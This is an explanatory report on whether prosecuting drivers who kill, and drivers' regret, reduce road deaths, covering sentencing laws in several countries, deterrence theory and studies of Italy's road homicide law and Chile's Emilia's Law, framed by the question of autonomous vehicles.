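# Criminal liability, driver regret and road deaths: what prosecuting individuals changes, and what follows for autonomous vehicles

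## Road deaths and the offences drivers are charged with

In most countries, a driver who kills someone can face criminal charges, and the possible sentence is usually much heavier than for the same bad driving when nobody is harmed. Many such drivers also live with lasting regret, whatever a court decides. Politicians, campaigners and ordinary road users often believe that the threat of prison and the dread of killing somebody make people drive carefully. This belief matters more now that companies run cars with no driver who could go to prison or feel regret, and some people object to the technology for that reason. The strength of their objection depends largely on how many deaths prosecution and regret prevent today by making human drivers more careful.

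### The death toll

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). They remain the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29. The 21% is the fall in the death rate since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to *WHO new data* (2026), a notice from iRAP, a charity that assesses the safety of roads. A *Lancet Public Health* study found that the global death rate fell by more than 30% between 1990 and 2023, with little of the improvement in lower-income countries, according to an Associated Press summary in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Road deaths declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026).

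The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, estimated that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles travelled (*Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*, 2026). The rate fell again in the first half of 2026, to 1.02, with 16,750 deaths (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 2026).

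The European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026) gives a final total of 19,350 road deaths in the European Union in 2025. Great Britain had 1,538, according to the transport research company TRL (2026), which took the figure from the government's final statistics. NISRA's *Fifty-six people died on Northern Ireland's roads in 2025* (2026) reports the other 56 deaths in the UK total of 1,594.

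| | Deaths in 2025 | Per million people | Per billion vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,160,000 | about 141 | – |
| United States | 36,640 | about 107 | 11.0 |
| European Union | 19,350 | 43 | – |
| United Kingdom | 1,594 | about 23 | 4.5 (Great Britain only) |

Deaths per million people measure how large a threat the roads are to a population, while deaths per mile measure how dangerous a given amount of driving is. An American is more than four times as likely as a Briton to die on the road in a year, but a mile of driving is only about two and a half times as deadly in the United States as in Britain. Much of the gap in deaths per person therefore comes from the distance Americans drive. The British rate per mile is calculated by dividing deaths by the 342.6 billion vehicle miles in *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025* (2026).

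Within the EU the spread is nearly as wide. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (2026) reported 19 deaths per million people in Sweden in 2025 and 71 in Bulgaria. Both countries prosecute drivers who kill, so a country can have such laws and still have a high death rate. The two countries' roads, cars and incomes differ too much for the comparison to show what effect the laws have.

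### The ladder of offences

In England and Wales, the charge depends on how bad the driving was and on whether anyone died. The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving that falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Driving is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver. A driver can be convicted of either offence even if nobody is hurt. Careless driving carries a fine and penalty points, while dangerous driving carries up to two years in prison.

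If someone dies, prosecutors can bring a separate set of charges. Causing death by careless driving carries up to five years in prison. Causing death by dangerous driving has carried up to life since 2022, when Parliament raised the maximum from 14 years. Causing death by careless driving while under the influence of drink or drugs also carries up to life. The driver need not have meant any harm. In their comparison of European laws, *"Vehicular homicide", a new Italian offence*, Marinelli, Pichini and colleagues (2016) explain that the prosecution has only to prove that the dangerous driving caused the death. Manslaughter, which also carries up to life, is the most serious charge for unintended killing, and prosecutors keep it for the worst cases, such as gross negligence in the face of an obvious risk of death. A driver who kills someone with a car, intending to kill or seriously injure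 them, commits murder.

The maximum sentence for causing death by dangerous driving in England and Wales is life imprisonment, but courts rarely impose it. The Sentencing Council's guideline, which took effect in 2023, sets a range of 2 to 18 years.

California grades vehicular manslaughter in much the same way. A driver who causes a death through ordinary negligence can get up to a year in county jail, and one who does so through gross negligence can get up to six years in state prison. If gross negligence is combined with drink or drugs, the maximum for a first offender is ten years. Since a 1981 ruling by the state's supreme court, prosecutors have also been able to charge a drunk driver with second-degree murder if the driver knew that the driving endangered life and went ahead anyway. The sentence for that is 15 years to life.

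Italy's 2016 road homicide law sets minimum as well as maximum sentences, which road.cc, a British cycling news site, found especially striking when it compared Italy with Britain. The basic offence carries 2 to 7 years in prison. Listed kinds of dangerous driving carry 5 to 10 years, and severe drunkenness or drug use carries 8 to 12. A court can cut the sentence by up to half if the driver's conduct was not the only cause of the death. The maximum for a driver who kills several people is 18 years, according to Marinelli and colleagues.

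Japan's *Act on Punishment of Acts Inflicting Death or Injury on Others* (2013) deals specifically with deaths and injuries caused by driving. Under the 2017 version, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, a driver who kills through a lack of due care faces up to 7 years in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. "Dangerous driving" that causes death carries at least one year in prison, and Japan's Penal Code generally limits fixed prison terms to 20 years. A separate offence in the Act, with a maximum of 12 years, covers impaired drivers who cause a death or injury and then drink more or leave the scene to hide how much alcohol was in their blood at the time.

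| Prison terms for causing one death | Ordinary carelessness | Dangerous or grossly negligent driving | Drink or drugs involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | up to 5 years | up to life | up to life |
| California | up to 1 year | up to 6 years | up to 10 years with gross negligence; 15 years to life for murder |
| Italy | 2 to 7 years | 5 to 10 years | 8 to 12 years if severe |
| Japan | up to 7 years | 1 to 20 years | up to 15 years, or 1 to 20 in the gravest cases |

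The columns match only roughly, since each country draws its own line between carelessness and danger.

### Two drivers at one red light

Suppose two drivers in England go through the same red light on different evenings, at the same speed and equally inattentive. The first crosses an empty road and, if caught by a camera, usually gets a £100 penalty and three points on their licence. The second hits and kills a pedestrian, and faces up to five years in prison if the court judges the driving careless, or up to life if it judges the driving dangerous. Both drove the same way, and the penalties differ only because a pedestrian stepped off the kerb in front of the second driver.

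The second driver has committed a *result offence*, a crime that exists only if harm follows. Running the red light, like speeding or drunk driving, is a *conduct offence*, a crime whether or not anyone is hurt. Conduct offences can be serious. In Spain, as Marinelli and colleagues describe, reckless driving that endangers other people carries six months to two years in prison even if nobody is hurt. But harm usually affects the sentence more than conduct does. In England, dangerous driving carries up to two years in prison, and the same driving carries up to life if it kills someone.

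The charge can also depend on the driver's state of mind. Under the Japanese Law Translation text, deliberately ignoring a red signal at a speed that could seriously endanger traffic counts as dangerous driving, which carries a minimum sentence of one year if someone dies. A driver who failed to notice the signal would fall under the negligence offence.

Philosophers call this kind of difference in blame *moral luck*. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in 1976, and Thomas Nagel's reply to him set out the best-known version of the puzzle. Nearly everyone blames a drunk driver who swerves onto a pavement and kills a child more than an equally drunk driver who swerves onto an empty one, yet it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not control. Either the first driver gets too much blame, the second gets too little, or luck really can make a person more guilty. A reader commenting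 on the road.cc article argued that courts should sentence both drivers alike, because whether anyone dies is close to random. Many bereaved families would answer that such a sentence ignores the person who died. This dispute is about what drivers deserve, and it leaves open whether heavier sentences for deaths make future deaths less likely.

### The two claims

The popular belief combines two independent claims. One is that prosecuting drivers who kill lowers the death rate. The best reason to accept it is that drivers choose much of what makes driving deadly, such as how fast to go, whether to drive home after drinking and whether to pick up the phone. People tend to do less of something when the penalty is higher, and years in prison are a severe penalty. Although courts imprison only a few drivers, the threat can reach millions who hear of a case. Deterring even a small share of them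 would be worthwhile, since a 1% reduction in EU road deaths would mean about 190 fewer deaths a year.

This claim is about prosecution after a death. Police and courts also punish speeding and drunk driving when nobody is hurt, and those penalties might be effective even if sentences for killing have little effect.

The other claim is that drivers' regret lowers the death rate. The strongest argument for it is that regret can influence drivers even where there are no police. A driver alone on a country road at night has little chance of meeting a patrol car, but knows what it would be like to have killed someone. The British government's THINK! road safety campaign relies on this idea in *Speed. Check it or regret it* (2026), a series of advertisements aimed at men aged 17 to 35 and due to run until 31 December 2026. The advertisements warn of a fine, an arrest or a ban, and also that driving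 a few miles per hour over the limit can turn a trip into a tragedy. The campaign is good evidence that officials believe expected regret slows people down, but it doesn't show that they are right. Drivers can anticipate regret before any crash, whereas what Williams called agent-regret, the distress of having caused harm even without fault, comes only afterwards.

### How researchers measure a law's effect

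To estimate a law's effect on road deaths, researchers often use an *interrupted time series*. They project the trend and seasonal pattern in monthly deaths from before the law, then compare the projection with the deaths that followed. A simple version fits the equation log(D) = a + bt + cL, where D is the number of deaths in a month, t counts the months, and L is 0 before the law and 1 after it. The term b captures the existing trend, and c measures the change when the law takes effect, so a value of −0.05 for c means about 5% fewer deaths than the trend predicted. Stronger studies add a comparison group, such as a neighbouring state that didn't change its law. If deaths fell equally in both places, the law probably didn't cause the fall.

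Both precautions matter because deaths were often falling anyway. In Great Britain they have tended downwards since 1979, though more slowly since 2010, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2024). US deaths fell from 42,721 in 2022 to 36,640 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). A state that toughened its law at the end of 2022 and matched the national average would have seen deaths fall by 14%, even if the law had no effect. The trend is also not always easy to estimate. The US rate was 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014, then rose, and had fallen back only to 1.10 by 2025, so a projection from data starting in 2014 differs from one starting in 2022.

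Legislators also tend to act after shocking crashes. In Britain a drunk driver in a stolen car killed two men in 2014, and their fiancées gathered more than 100,000 signatures for sentences of up to 14 years for each death. According to road.cc, when the Italian law passed, the interior minister wrote that he had owed it to a friend. If a law follows an unusually bad year, deaths will probably fall towards the average whatever the law contains (regression to the mean). A shocking crash may also bring news coverage and extra policing, which could change driving before any court applies the new sentence.

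Small numbers can cause the opposite error by hiding a real effect. Estonia's road deaths rose by 17% in 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Road safety statistics 2024*, which cautions that the absolute numbers are small. They fell by 38% in 2025, according to the preliminary count in ETSC's *New EU figures show 3% dip in road deaths* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe's sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 43. In a country that averages 43 deaths a year, the count would vary by chance between about 30 and 56 in most years. A law that prevented one death in ten would save about four lives a year, too few to distinguish from that variation. A simple before-and-after comparison needs roughly 730 deaths in the period before the law for a 10% fall to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Great Britain has that many road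 deaths in about six months, while Estonia would take 17 years at its 2025 rate.

Researchers can get a larger count by adding serious injuries to deaths, but the two do not always rise and fall together. Highways Magazine reported that in Great Britain in 2025, deaths fell by 4% while the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 1.5%.

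## How a threatened punishment could change driving

Criminologists call the effect of a threatened punishment on people who have never received it *general deterrence*. The threat of prosecution after a death can save a life this way only if a driver knows that killing someone can lead to prison, thinks they might have a fatal crash, and expects to be convicted if they do. They must also weigh this up before or while driving and, as a result, drive differently in a way that prevents a death.

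### Becker's model

The usual starting point is a theory by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending their time and money in some other way. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. Becker meant the theory to cover traffic violations as well as robbery and murder. In symbols, the expected value of an offence is

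pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence, f is the penalty, p is the chance of punishment, and U (for "utility") measures how much the person values each outcome. For someone who simply adds up gains and losses, this comes to Y − pf. The threat then weighs p × f, the chance of the penalty times its size.

For a conduct offence such as speeding, the expected penalty is therefore the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. A result offence needs a slightly longer formula, because careful drivers also kill people occasionally and can face charges for it. What a driver adds by taking a risk is

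(chance of killing if risky − chance of killing if careful) × chance of conviction × sentence.

### The sums for an Italian driver

Police in Italy reported 1,099 people for road homicide in 2025 (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Road deaths*). The country had 39.1 million active driving licences in November 2022 (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti, *Distribuzione punti patente in Italia*, 2022). That is about one person reported in the year for every 35,600 active licences.

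Losing licence points is far more common than being reported for road homicide. In the first six and a half years of Italy's points system, which began in 2003, drivers lost points for 14.4 million offences, according to Trasporti-Italia's *Asaps, il flop della patente a punti*. That is about one offence a year for every 16 licences, roughly 2,200 times the rate of road-homicide reports. Recent figures cover only some police forces. The state traffic police deducted 2.86 million points in 2024, according to Trasporti-Italia's *Polizia Stradale*, up from 2.12 million in 2022, according to Polizia di Stato's *Consuntivo Polizia Stradale 2022*. Blitz Quotidiano put the average at about four points per offence, so the 2024 figure represents some 700,000 offences, about 600 times the number of people reported for killing someone.

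Drivers decide how to behave one trip at a time, so the chance per trip matters too. Istat's *Incidenti stradali* (2026), the annual crash report of Italy's statistics institute, gives 102.7 million journeys on an average weekday, 60.8% of them by car. If every day were like a weekday, there would be about 23 billion car journeys a year and one road-homicide report for about every 20 million of them. The true chance per drive is somewhat higher because the total includes passengers' journeys.

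Suppose speeding doubles a driver's chance of killing someone, from 1 in 20 million to 2 in 20 million. Suppose also that courts convict everyone the police report, and that each convicted driver serves three years. Three years is the middle of three scenarios in Bruzzone, Castriota and Tonin's *Points or Prison?* (2019), an economic study of Italian driving penalties. Speeding then adds one 20-millionth of three years, or about five seconds in prison, to the driver's expected penalty.

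Istat lists 2.76 million speeding fines in 2025, about one for every 8,300 car journeys. If drivers break the limit on one journey in ten, the chance of a fine on a speeding journey is about 1 in 830. Certifico's *Tabella punti Patente Codice della Strada* (2025) lists a minimum fine of €173 and the loss of three licence points for exceeding the limit by 10 to 40 km/h.

| One speeding trip in Italy | Prosecution after a death | Speeding fine |
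|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of the penalty | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 830 |
| Penalty | 3 years in prison | €173 and 3 points |
| Expected penalty | 5 seconds in prison | 21 cents and 0.004 points |

Even without counting the points, a driver would have to consider a year in prison as bad as losing €1.4 million for the threat of prison to match the threat of the fine. But if a trip is ten times as deadly as a careful one, the expected prison time rises to about 43 seconds and, with the same fine, the break-even value of a year in prison falls to about €150,000. Many people would put it higher than that, so prosecution may not be the weaker threat for the worst driving.

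They do show that both threats are small compared with what a driver gains by driving faster. The average Italian journey is 9.2 km, and driving it at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves nearly two minutes. Five seconds in prison would outweigh that saving only if time in prison were more than 20 times as unpleasant as time spent driving. Doubling the sentence would add another five seconds.

### Knowing the law and expecting a crash

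Most drivers presumably know that killing someone can lead to prison, but few could say how their country's law distinguishes careless from dangerous driving, or what the maximum sentence is for causing a death by either. When a government raises a maximum from 14 years to life, it is therefore changing a penalty that many drivers did not know.

People do notice some legal changes. *Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes a US survey of young men around the age at which adult courts take over from juvenile courts. On average, their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached that age, but there was no convincing sign that the heavier penalty they expected led them to offend less.

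Drivers must also believe that they could kill someone, but many think they are safer than other drivers. In a 1981 study by the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of the American students and 77% of the Swedish students put themselves in the safer half of drivers. Someone who thinks that fatal crashes happen to worse drivers can support long sentences without feeling threatened by them.

People can also misjudge very small chances. Bruzzone and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, point out that people sometimes exaggerate the chance of unlikely events, as buyers of lottery tickets do, but may ignore such events if they have never experienced one. Someone who speeds home every night for a year and always arrives safely feels they have good evidence that speeding is harmless, even if it has doubled their chance of killing somebody. Over 50 years of driving, the Italian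 rate adds up to about a 1 in 700 chance of a road-homicide report, which sounds worth worrying about, but people decide how to drive one trip at a time, when the chance is much smaller.

Bruzzone and colleagues suggested that neglect might explain why drivers would respond weakly to prison sentences, but they had data only on crashes, not on what drivers believed. A widely reported trial could have the opposite effect and make prison seem more likely than it is, at least for a while.

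### Certainty and severity

Researchers distinguish the *certainty* of a punishment (how likely it is) from its *severity* (how heavy it is) and its *swiftness* (how soon it comes). In Becker's model, a 1% rise in certainty has the same effect as a 1% rise in severity on someone who is neutral about risk. A 10% chance of losing €1,000 and a 1% chance of losing €10,000 both carry an average loss of €100, but cautious people usually dread the second more. The model therefore implies that raising severity should deter cautious people more than raising certainty by the same percentage, and that the reverse should hold for people who enjoy risk.

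The evidence mostly suggests that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Becker remarked that people with judicial experience already believed this, and that no prominent theory explained it. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviewed research on how people's estimates of their own risk affect rule-breaking, and ranked the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's work, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment.

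Nagin bases his case on a few studies, none of them about driving, that separated the effect of the threat from other influences. Individual crime records in Florida showed almost no sudden drop in offending at 18, when penalties jump. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicide. California's "three strikes" law is the main exception. People with two strikes, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had narrowly avoided a second strike. Severe penalties can deter, then, but this effect took the threat of a very long sentence, aimed at people who had already been through the courts.

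Part of the explanation is that the first years of a sentence deter more than the later ones. Someone who is not put off by ten years in prison is unlikely to be put off by twelve. Nagin also points to the consequences of an arrest whatever the court decides, such as angering family and friends or losing a job. Delay may weaken the threat as well. Italian criminal trials usually take three to six years, according to Bruzzone and colleagues, whereas a driver loses points soon after the offence. In theory, the effect of delay is less clear, and Nagin notes that some people would rather get a prison term over with.

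Nagin then refines the claim about certainty. Punishment follows only if police catch the offender, prosecutors bring charges, a court convicts and a judge imposes a sentence, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step. Nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the chance of getting caught. It doesn't show that governments can deter people by making prison more likely after an arrest, for instance through mandatory minimum sentences.

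Dangerous drivers are unlikely to be punished for killing someone because hardly any dangerous trip kills anyone. Those who do kill are usually still at the roadside when the police arrive, so catching them is rarely difficult. A government can catch more drunk drivers by carrying out more breath tests, but it has no comparable way to make punishment for killing more certain, because chance decides which bad drivers kill. Almost all it can do with a result offence is make the sentence heavier, and the evidence that heavier sentences deter people is weaker than the evidence that more certain punishment does.

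### Attention at the wheel

The threat of punishment can only influence what drivers choose to do, and many crashes don't begin with a choice. Distracted or hesitant driving was the most common cause that Italian police recorded for injury crashes in 2025, at 15.1%, according to Istat. Failing to give way or obey a signal accounted for 12.6%, and driving too fast for 7.8%. Officers judged the causes at the scene and gave no specific cause in 23.7% of cases.

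A driver who looks left, fails to see a motorcycle and pulls out is not choosing to risk prison to save time. A longer sentence gives that driver no new reason to look, because they believe they have looked already. Fear of punishment could at most make people concentrate harder in general, and few people can keep that up through a daily commute.

Some inattention does start with a decision, though, such as picking up a phone or setting off after a bad night's sleep, and the threat of punishment could influence that decision. It could also influence the decision to drink and drive. The Italian traffic police and Carabinieri linked alcohol to 7.7% of the crashes they recorded. Drunk drivers are in poor condition to weigh up a punishment, so the threat has a better chance of working earlier, when they are deciding whether to take the car to the bar.

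Even when drivers change their behavior, deaths may not fall. Bruzzone and colleagues cite a study in which bans on texting and calling while driving reduced phone use but not crashes or casualties.

### What drivers already stand to lose

Drivers who take risks usually endanger themselves as well. Istat counted 2,089 drivers and riders among Italy's road deaths in 2025, and 47% of them, or about 990, were driving a car or goods vehicle. Police reported 1,099 people for road homicide, so a driver is about as likely to die in a crash as to be reported for killing someone. If the average driver who died lost 40 years of life and everyone reported spent three years in prison, prison would add only about 8% to the years that drivers already stood to lose.

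Someone who drives fast round blind bends at night has already disregarded the danger of dying, which is much worse than three years in prison. People don't fear things in strict proportion to the years they could lose, though, and some who never think about their own death might still dread a trial.

The argument is much weaker where the likely victim is on foot. In Italy in 2025, collisions between vehicles and pedestrians killed 419 pedestrians and eight people on or in the vehicles, five of them motorcyclists. Collisions between cars and ordinary bicycles killed 107 cyclists and no car occupants. A driver on a town street who cares only about their own safety has little reason to slow down, and the prospect of prison gives them one. If prosecution after a death deters anyone, the effect should be clearest on such streets.

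### How many deaths prosecution can reach

Many road deaths leave nobody to prosecute. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, about 950 of the 3,030 people who died on Italian roads in 2024 (31%) died in crashes involving a single vehicle. According to Istat, which may classify crashes slightly differently, the figure for 2025 was 831 of 2,868 (29%). In many of these crashes, the only person at fault is the driver who died. The main exception is a crash that kills a passenger but not the driver, who can then be charged.

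Collisions between vehicles reduce the share further, because the driver at fault is sometimes among the dead. Police recorded 1,062 road homicides in 2025, equal to 37% of the year's deaths. One crash can kill several people, so the share of deaths that led to a report may be a little higher, but police reported nobody in about three deaths out of five.

The threat could prevent deaths outside the 37% that lead to a report, because a driver who slows down for fear of killing a pedestrian is also less likely to hit a tree. The figures count only deaths that happen despite the present law, so they can't show how many it already prevents. They are more useful for judging what a tougher law might add. If heavier sentences prevented one in twenty of the deaths that now lead to a report, Italy would have about 53 fewer deaths a year, just under 2% of the total. To detect a fall that small, a simple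 before-and-after comparison would need about 19,000 deaths from the period before the law, or nearly seven years of Italian data. A study that finds no effect from such a law usually can't rule out an effect of this size.

### Slow change through norms

Defenders of heavy sentences can reply that these calculations leave out part of how punishment works. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes argued in the 1960s and 1970s that criminal law also has a moral influence. In his view, when courts treat an act as a serious crime year after year, people come to see it as wrong, and in time most of them stop considering it. A driver who sees drunk driving this way calls a taxi without weighing the risk of prison.

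The Italian calculations support this reply somewhat. A driver who compared two minutes saved with five seconds in prison and a 21-cent fine would speed on nearly every trip, yet many people keep to the limit when no camera is in sight. Concern for their own safety explains part of that, and habit and conscience probably explain much of the rest. Norms could even reduce inattention, which calculation hardly affects, if enough people came to think it shameful to drive with a phone within reach.

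It isn't clear that norms against dangerous driving depend on long sentences for drivers who kill. The social consequences that Nagin describes can follow from an arrest alone, however light the sentence. Fines and bans for speeding or drunk driving also express disapproval, and they reach far more people. Reserving heavy sentences for drivers who kill might even suggest that the real wrong is the death, which would let people who drive badly but get home safely feel innocent. Changing norms can also lead to longer sentences, since parliaments tend to raise sentences after the public has become less tolerant.

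Slow effects are also hard to test. If a law changes attitudes over ten years, deaths will move gradually away from their old trend, and a simple interrupted time series may miss the change because it is designed to detect a sudden drop. Researchers can allow for this by adding a term to the equation, dL(t − t₀), which is zero until the law begins in month t₀ and then changes the slope of the trend by d. A negative d would mean that deaths fell faster afterwards than before. But cars, roads and policing also change over ten years, so a comparison group matters even more than it does for a sudden drop.

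## What happened when countries raised penalties for killing someone with a car

Japan, Chile, Italy, South Korea and Britain have all raised the penalty for killing someone with a car since 2001. Most of these laws took effect nationwide on a single day, so researchers usually can't compare a region with a neighbour still under the old law and must rely on the trend beforehand. In most of these countries something else changed at about the same time, such as the alcohol limit, the number of cameras or the amount of news coverage. Italy and Chile come closest to a test of the penalty alone.

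### Italy, 2016

Italy's road homicide law took effect on 25 March 2016. Before then, drivers who killed someone could go to prison, but according to Bruzzone and colleagues this was so unlikely that the Ministry of Justice didn't collect figures on it. Judges could give people without a criminal record the minimum term and then reduce it for mitigating circumstances, which usually left a sentence short enough to suspend or serve at home. The new law made prison a real prospect. It also added prison terms for causing serious injury, and drivers who killed someone could lose their licence for up to 15 years, or up to 30 years if they fled the scene. Penalties for minor traffic offences stayed the same.

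Bruzzone and colleagues compared this law with the licence points system of July 2003, whose penalties are far milder and far more common. Drivers start with 20 points, lose some for each offence, and temporarily lose their licence when the points run out.

The researchers used police records of every Italian crash that killed or injured someone between January 1996 and December 2016, over 4.5 million records, and counted the casualties for each day. They compared the 282 days before the road homicide law with the 282 days after it, when their data ended. For the points system they used 300 days on each side. Their method was regression discontinuity in time, which is similar to interrupted time series analysis. They adjusted for the day of the week, the month, public holidays, the oil price, the previous day's count and the long-run trend, and attributed the remaining change to the law.

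| | Points system, 2003 | Road homicide law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per day before | 19.12 | 9.43 |
| Deaths per day after | 16.32 | 9.36 |
| Estimated effect on deaths per day | −2.26 (−11.8%) | −1.05 (−11.1%) |
| Estimated effect on injuries per day | −58 | −8 (not significant) |

Bruzzone and colleagues concluded that the points system was more effective. It prevented more than twice as many deaths per day, but there were also twice as many deaths to prevent in 2003. The two laws reduced deaths by nearly the same percentage, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (7% to 16% for points, 4.5% to 18% for road homicide). The laws differed more clearly in their effect on injuries. Estimates for a single law can also vary widely. De Paola and colleagues found that the same points system reduced deaths by 30%.

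The 11% estimate for the road homicide law is somewhat doubtful, because the raw number of deaths barely changed and the fall appears only after adjustments. Some adjustment is clearly right, since the period before the law included January to March, when road deaths are usually low, and the period after it included spring instead. But the estimate implies a surprisingly high number of deaths without the law. A reduction of 1.05 deaths a day over 282 days comes to about 295 deaths. Istat counted 3,283 deaths in 2016, so without the law there would have been nearly 3,580, more than in any year since 2012. The total was between 3,381 and 3,428 in each of the three years before the law, and 3,378 in 2017, the first full year under it.

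The effect may have been short-lived. When Bruzzone and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve to the data, deaths dropped at first and then seemed to return to their earlier level in less than a year. Perhaps publicity about the new law frightened people into driving carefully for a few months. The data end nine months after the law took effect, long before most drivers could have heard of anyone going to prison under it.

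The best evidence that the law had an effect is that deaths fell much more at night than by day, and more among men's crashes than women's. Deaths fell by 10.5% in crashes where every driver was a man, with no significant change in crashes that involved a woman driver. Men drink and drive more than women, and the law's heaviest sentences were for drunk drivers, so Bruzzone and colleagues suggest that some men drank less or left the car at home. They could not check this because they had no data on drivers' alcohol levels.

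Basili and Belloc (2018) used the same national crash records in their working paper, *Italian “Homicide Road Law”*, but found no reduction in either the chance that a crash killed anyone or the number of people it killed. They found weak evidence that the chance rose. In the published version, *The deterrence effect of ‘Vehicular Homicide Laws’* (2021), they found no systematic change in deaths per crash after adjusting for drivers, vehicles, roads, weather, province and changes over time, and called the law's short-run effect negligible.

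The two findings conflict even though the teams measured different things. Basili and Belloc measured deaths per crash, which would stay the same if a law prevented minor and fatal crashes in equal proportion, so they could have missed such an effect. But Bruzzone and colleagues found no significant fall in injuries, and the raw number of crashes rose from 476 to 494 a day. If deaths fell by 11% while crashes hardly changed, deaths per crash should also have fallen by roughly 11%, and Basili and Belloc found no such fall.

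Istat's annual totals fit Basili and Belloc's findings better. There were 19.6 deaths per 1,000 injury crashes in 2015, 18.7 in 2016, and 19.3 in both 2017 and 2018. The law may have caused the drop in 2016, but the rate had risen most of the way back by 2017.

The law doesn't appear to have had a large effect over the longer term either. Deaths fell from 3,283 in 2016 to 3,030 in 2024 and 2,868 in 2025. They fell by 16% between 2015 and 2025, about as much as in the five years before that. Progress also slowed elsewhere in Europe, so it is fairer to compare Italy with the EU. Between 2010 and 2019 deaths fell by 22.9% in Italy and 23.1% in the EU, although the law was in force for nearly four of those nine years. Since 2019 deaths have fallen less in Italy (9.6%) than in the EU (14.7%).

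Italy had 3,173 road deaths in 2019 and 3,159 in 2022, though the pandemic in between makes the comparison less reliable. If the law deterred drivers only once they saw people go to prison, the effect should have begun between those years, because trials take three to six years. The chance of facing a case also changed little. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, police reported 1,146 road homicides in 2016, equal to 35% of that year's deaths, compared with 37% in 2025.

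Bruzzone and colleagues also compared the value of the casualties the law prevented with the cost of prison and prisoners' lost earnings. They tried three scenarios for how many drivers would go to prison and for how long. In all three, they estimated that the law produced a net loss, ranging from €41 million to €1.92 billion a year, while the points system brought a gain of about €2.3 billion.

Much of the road homicide loss comes from imprisoning drivers who injured someone. They account for about two thirds of the prison time in each scenario because there are so many more of them than drivers who killed someone. On the same assumptions, three-year sentences for deaths alone would cost roughly €520 million a year, and the prevented deaths would be worth about €640 million. Prison for drivers who kill could therefore pay for itself if it cut deaths by 11% every year, but its costs would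 far exceed its benefits if the effect faded within months.

### Chile, 2014

In January 2013 a drunk driver hit a family's car in Chile and killed a nine-month-old girl, Emilia Silva. Public anger led to Emilia's Law, which took effect on 16 September 2014. The law requires a drunk driver who kills or severely injures someone to spend at least a year in prison. It also made it a crime to flee the scene or refuse an alcohol test. Chile's Zero Tolerance Law had already lowered alcohol limits and lengthened licence suspensions in March 2012, so researchers can compare the two approaches in the same country.

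García-Echalar and Rau (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Penalties in Drunk Driving Laws*, used police records from January 2009 to March 2018, including 48,019 crashes that officers attributed mainly to alcohol. They counted monthly crashes, injuries and deaths in each of 15 regions. Their model allowed each law to cause a sudden change and a gradual one, and adjusted for police stops and petrol sales.

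| Estimated change in alcohol-related crashes | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Tolerance Law, 2012 | −34% | −24% | −12% |
| Emilia's Law, 2014 | −22% | −27% | −31% |

Injuries fell by similar percentages. The growing effect of Emilia's Law is the best evidence from any of these countries that the threat of prison after a serious crash can change behaviour for more than a few months. The evidence is not conclusive, because García-Echalar and Rau had no comparison group. The more time passes after a law, the more likely it is that something else, such as cheaper taxis or changing attitudes to drink, contributed to the fall.

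García-Echalar and Rau found no statistically significant effect on deaths and concluded that the law had none, but their data don't support such a firm conclusion. They estimated a 21% fall in deaths, about the same as the initial fall in crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from a 43% fall to an 8% rise. Alcohol-related crashes killed fewer than one person per region per month on average, or about 165 people a year nationwide. With so few deaths, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if deaths fell by about 37% or more. The law could have saved 70 lives a year or none. García-Echalar and Rau mention low statistical power as a possible explanation for their result.

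Severe injuries were about five times as common as deaths, so the estimate for them is more precise. They fell by 8% at first, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 7% rise, while minor injuries fell by 20%. This suggests Emilia's Law did more to prevent minor crashes than serious ones.

García-Echalar and Rau attribute this to the heaviest drinkers ignoring the law. In 358,460 blood alcohol tests from the region around Santiago, the capital, they found that the average level fell slightly after Emilia's Law but the 90th and 95th percentiles did not change. Drivers at 0.08% or above were responsible for 79% of the deaths in alcohol-related crashes between 2012 and 2017.

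The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A man at the 85th percentile had a blood alcohol level of about 0.12%, well over the threshold for drunk driving, and levels at that percentile fell a little. So some of the drivers who cause most of the deaths may have responded to the law. The law also made it a crime to refuse a test, which may have changed who took one.

In *State or market?*, Nazif-Muñoz, Batomen and colleagues (2020) studied weekly figures from three Chilean urban areas between 2010 and 2017. They counted deaths and injuries together, including drivers and passengers but not pedestrians. After Emilia's Law, the combined rate fell by 41% in Santiago and 29% in Concepción but did not change significantly in Valparaíso.

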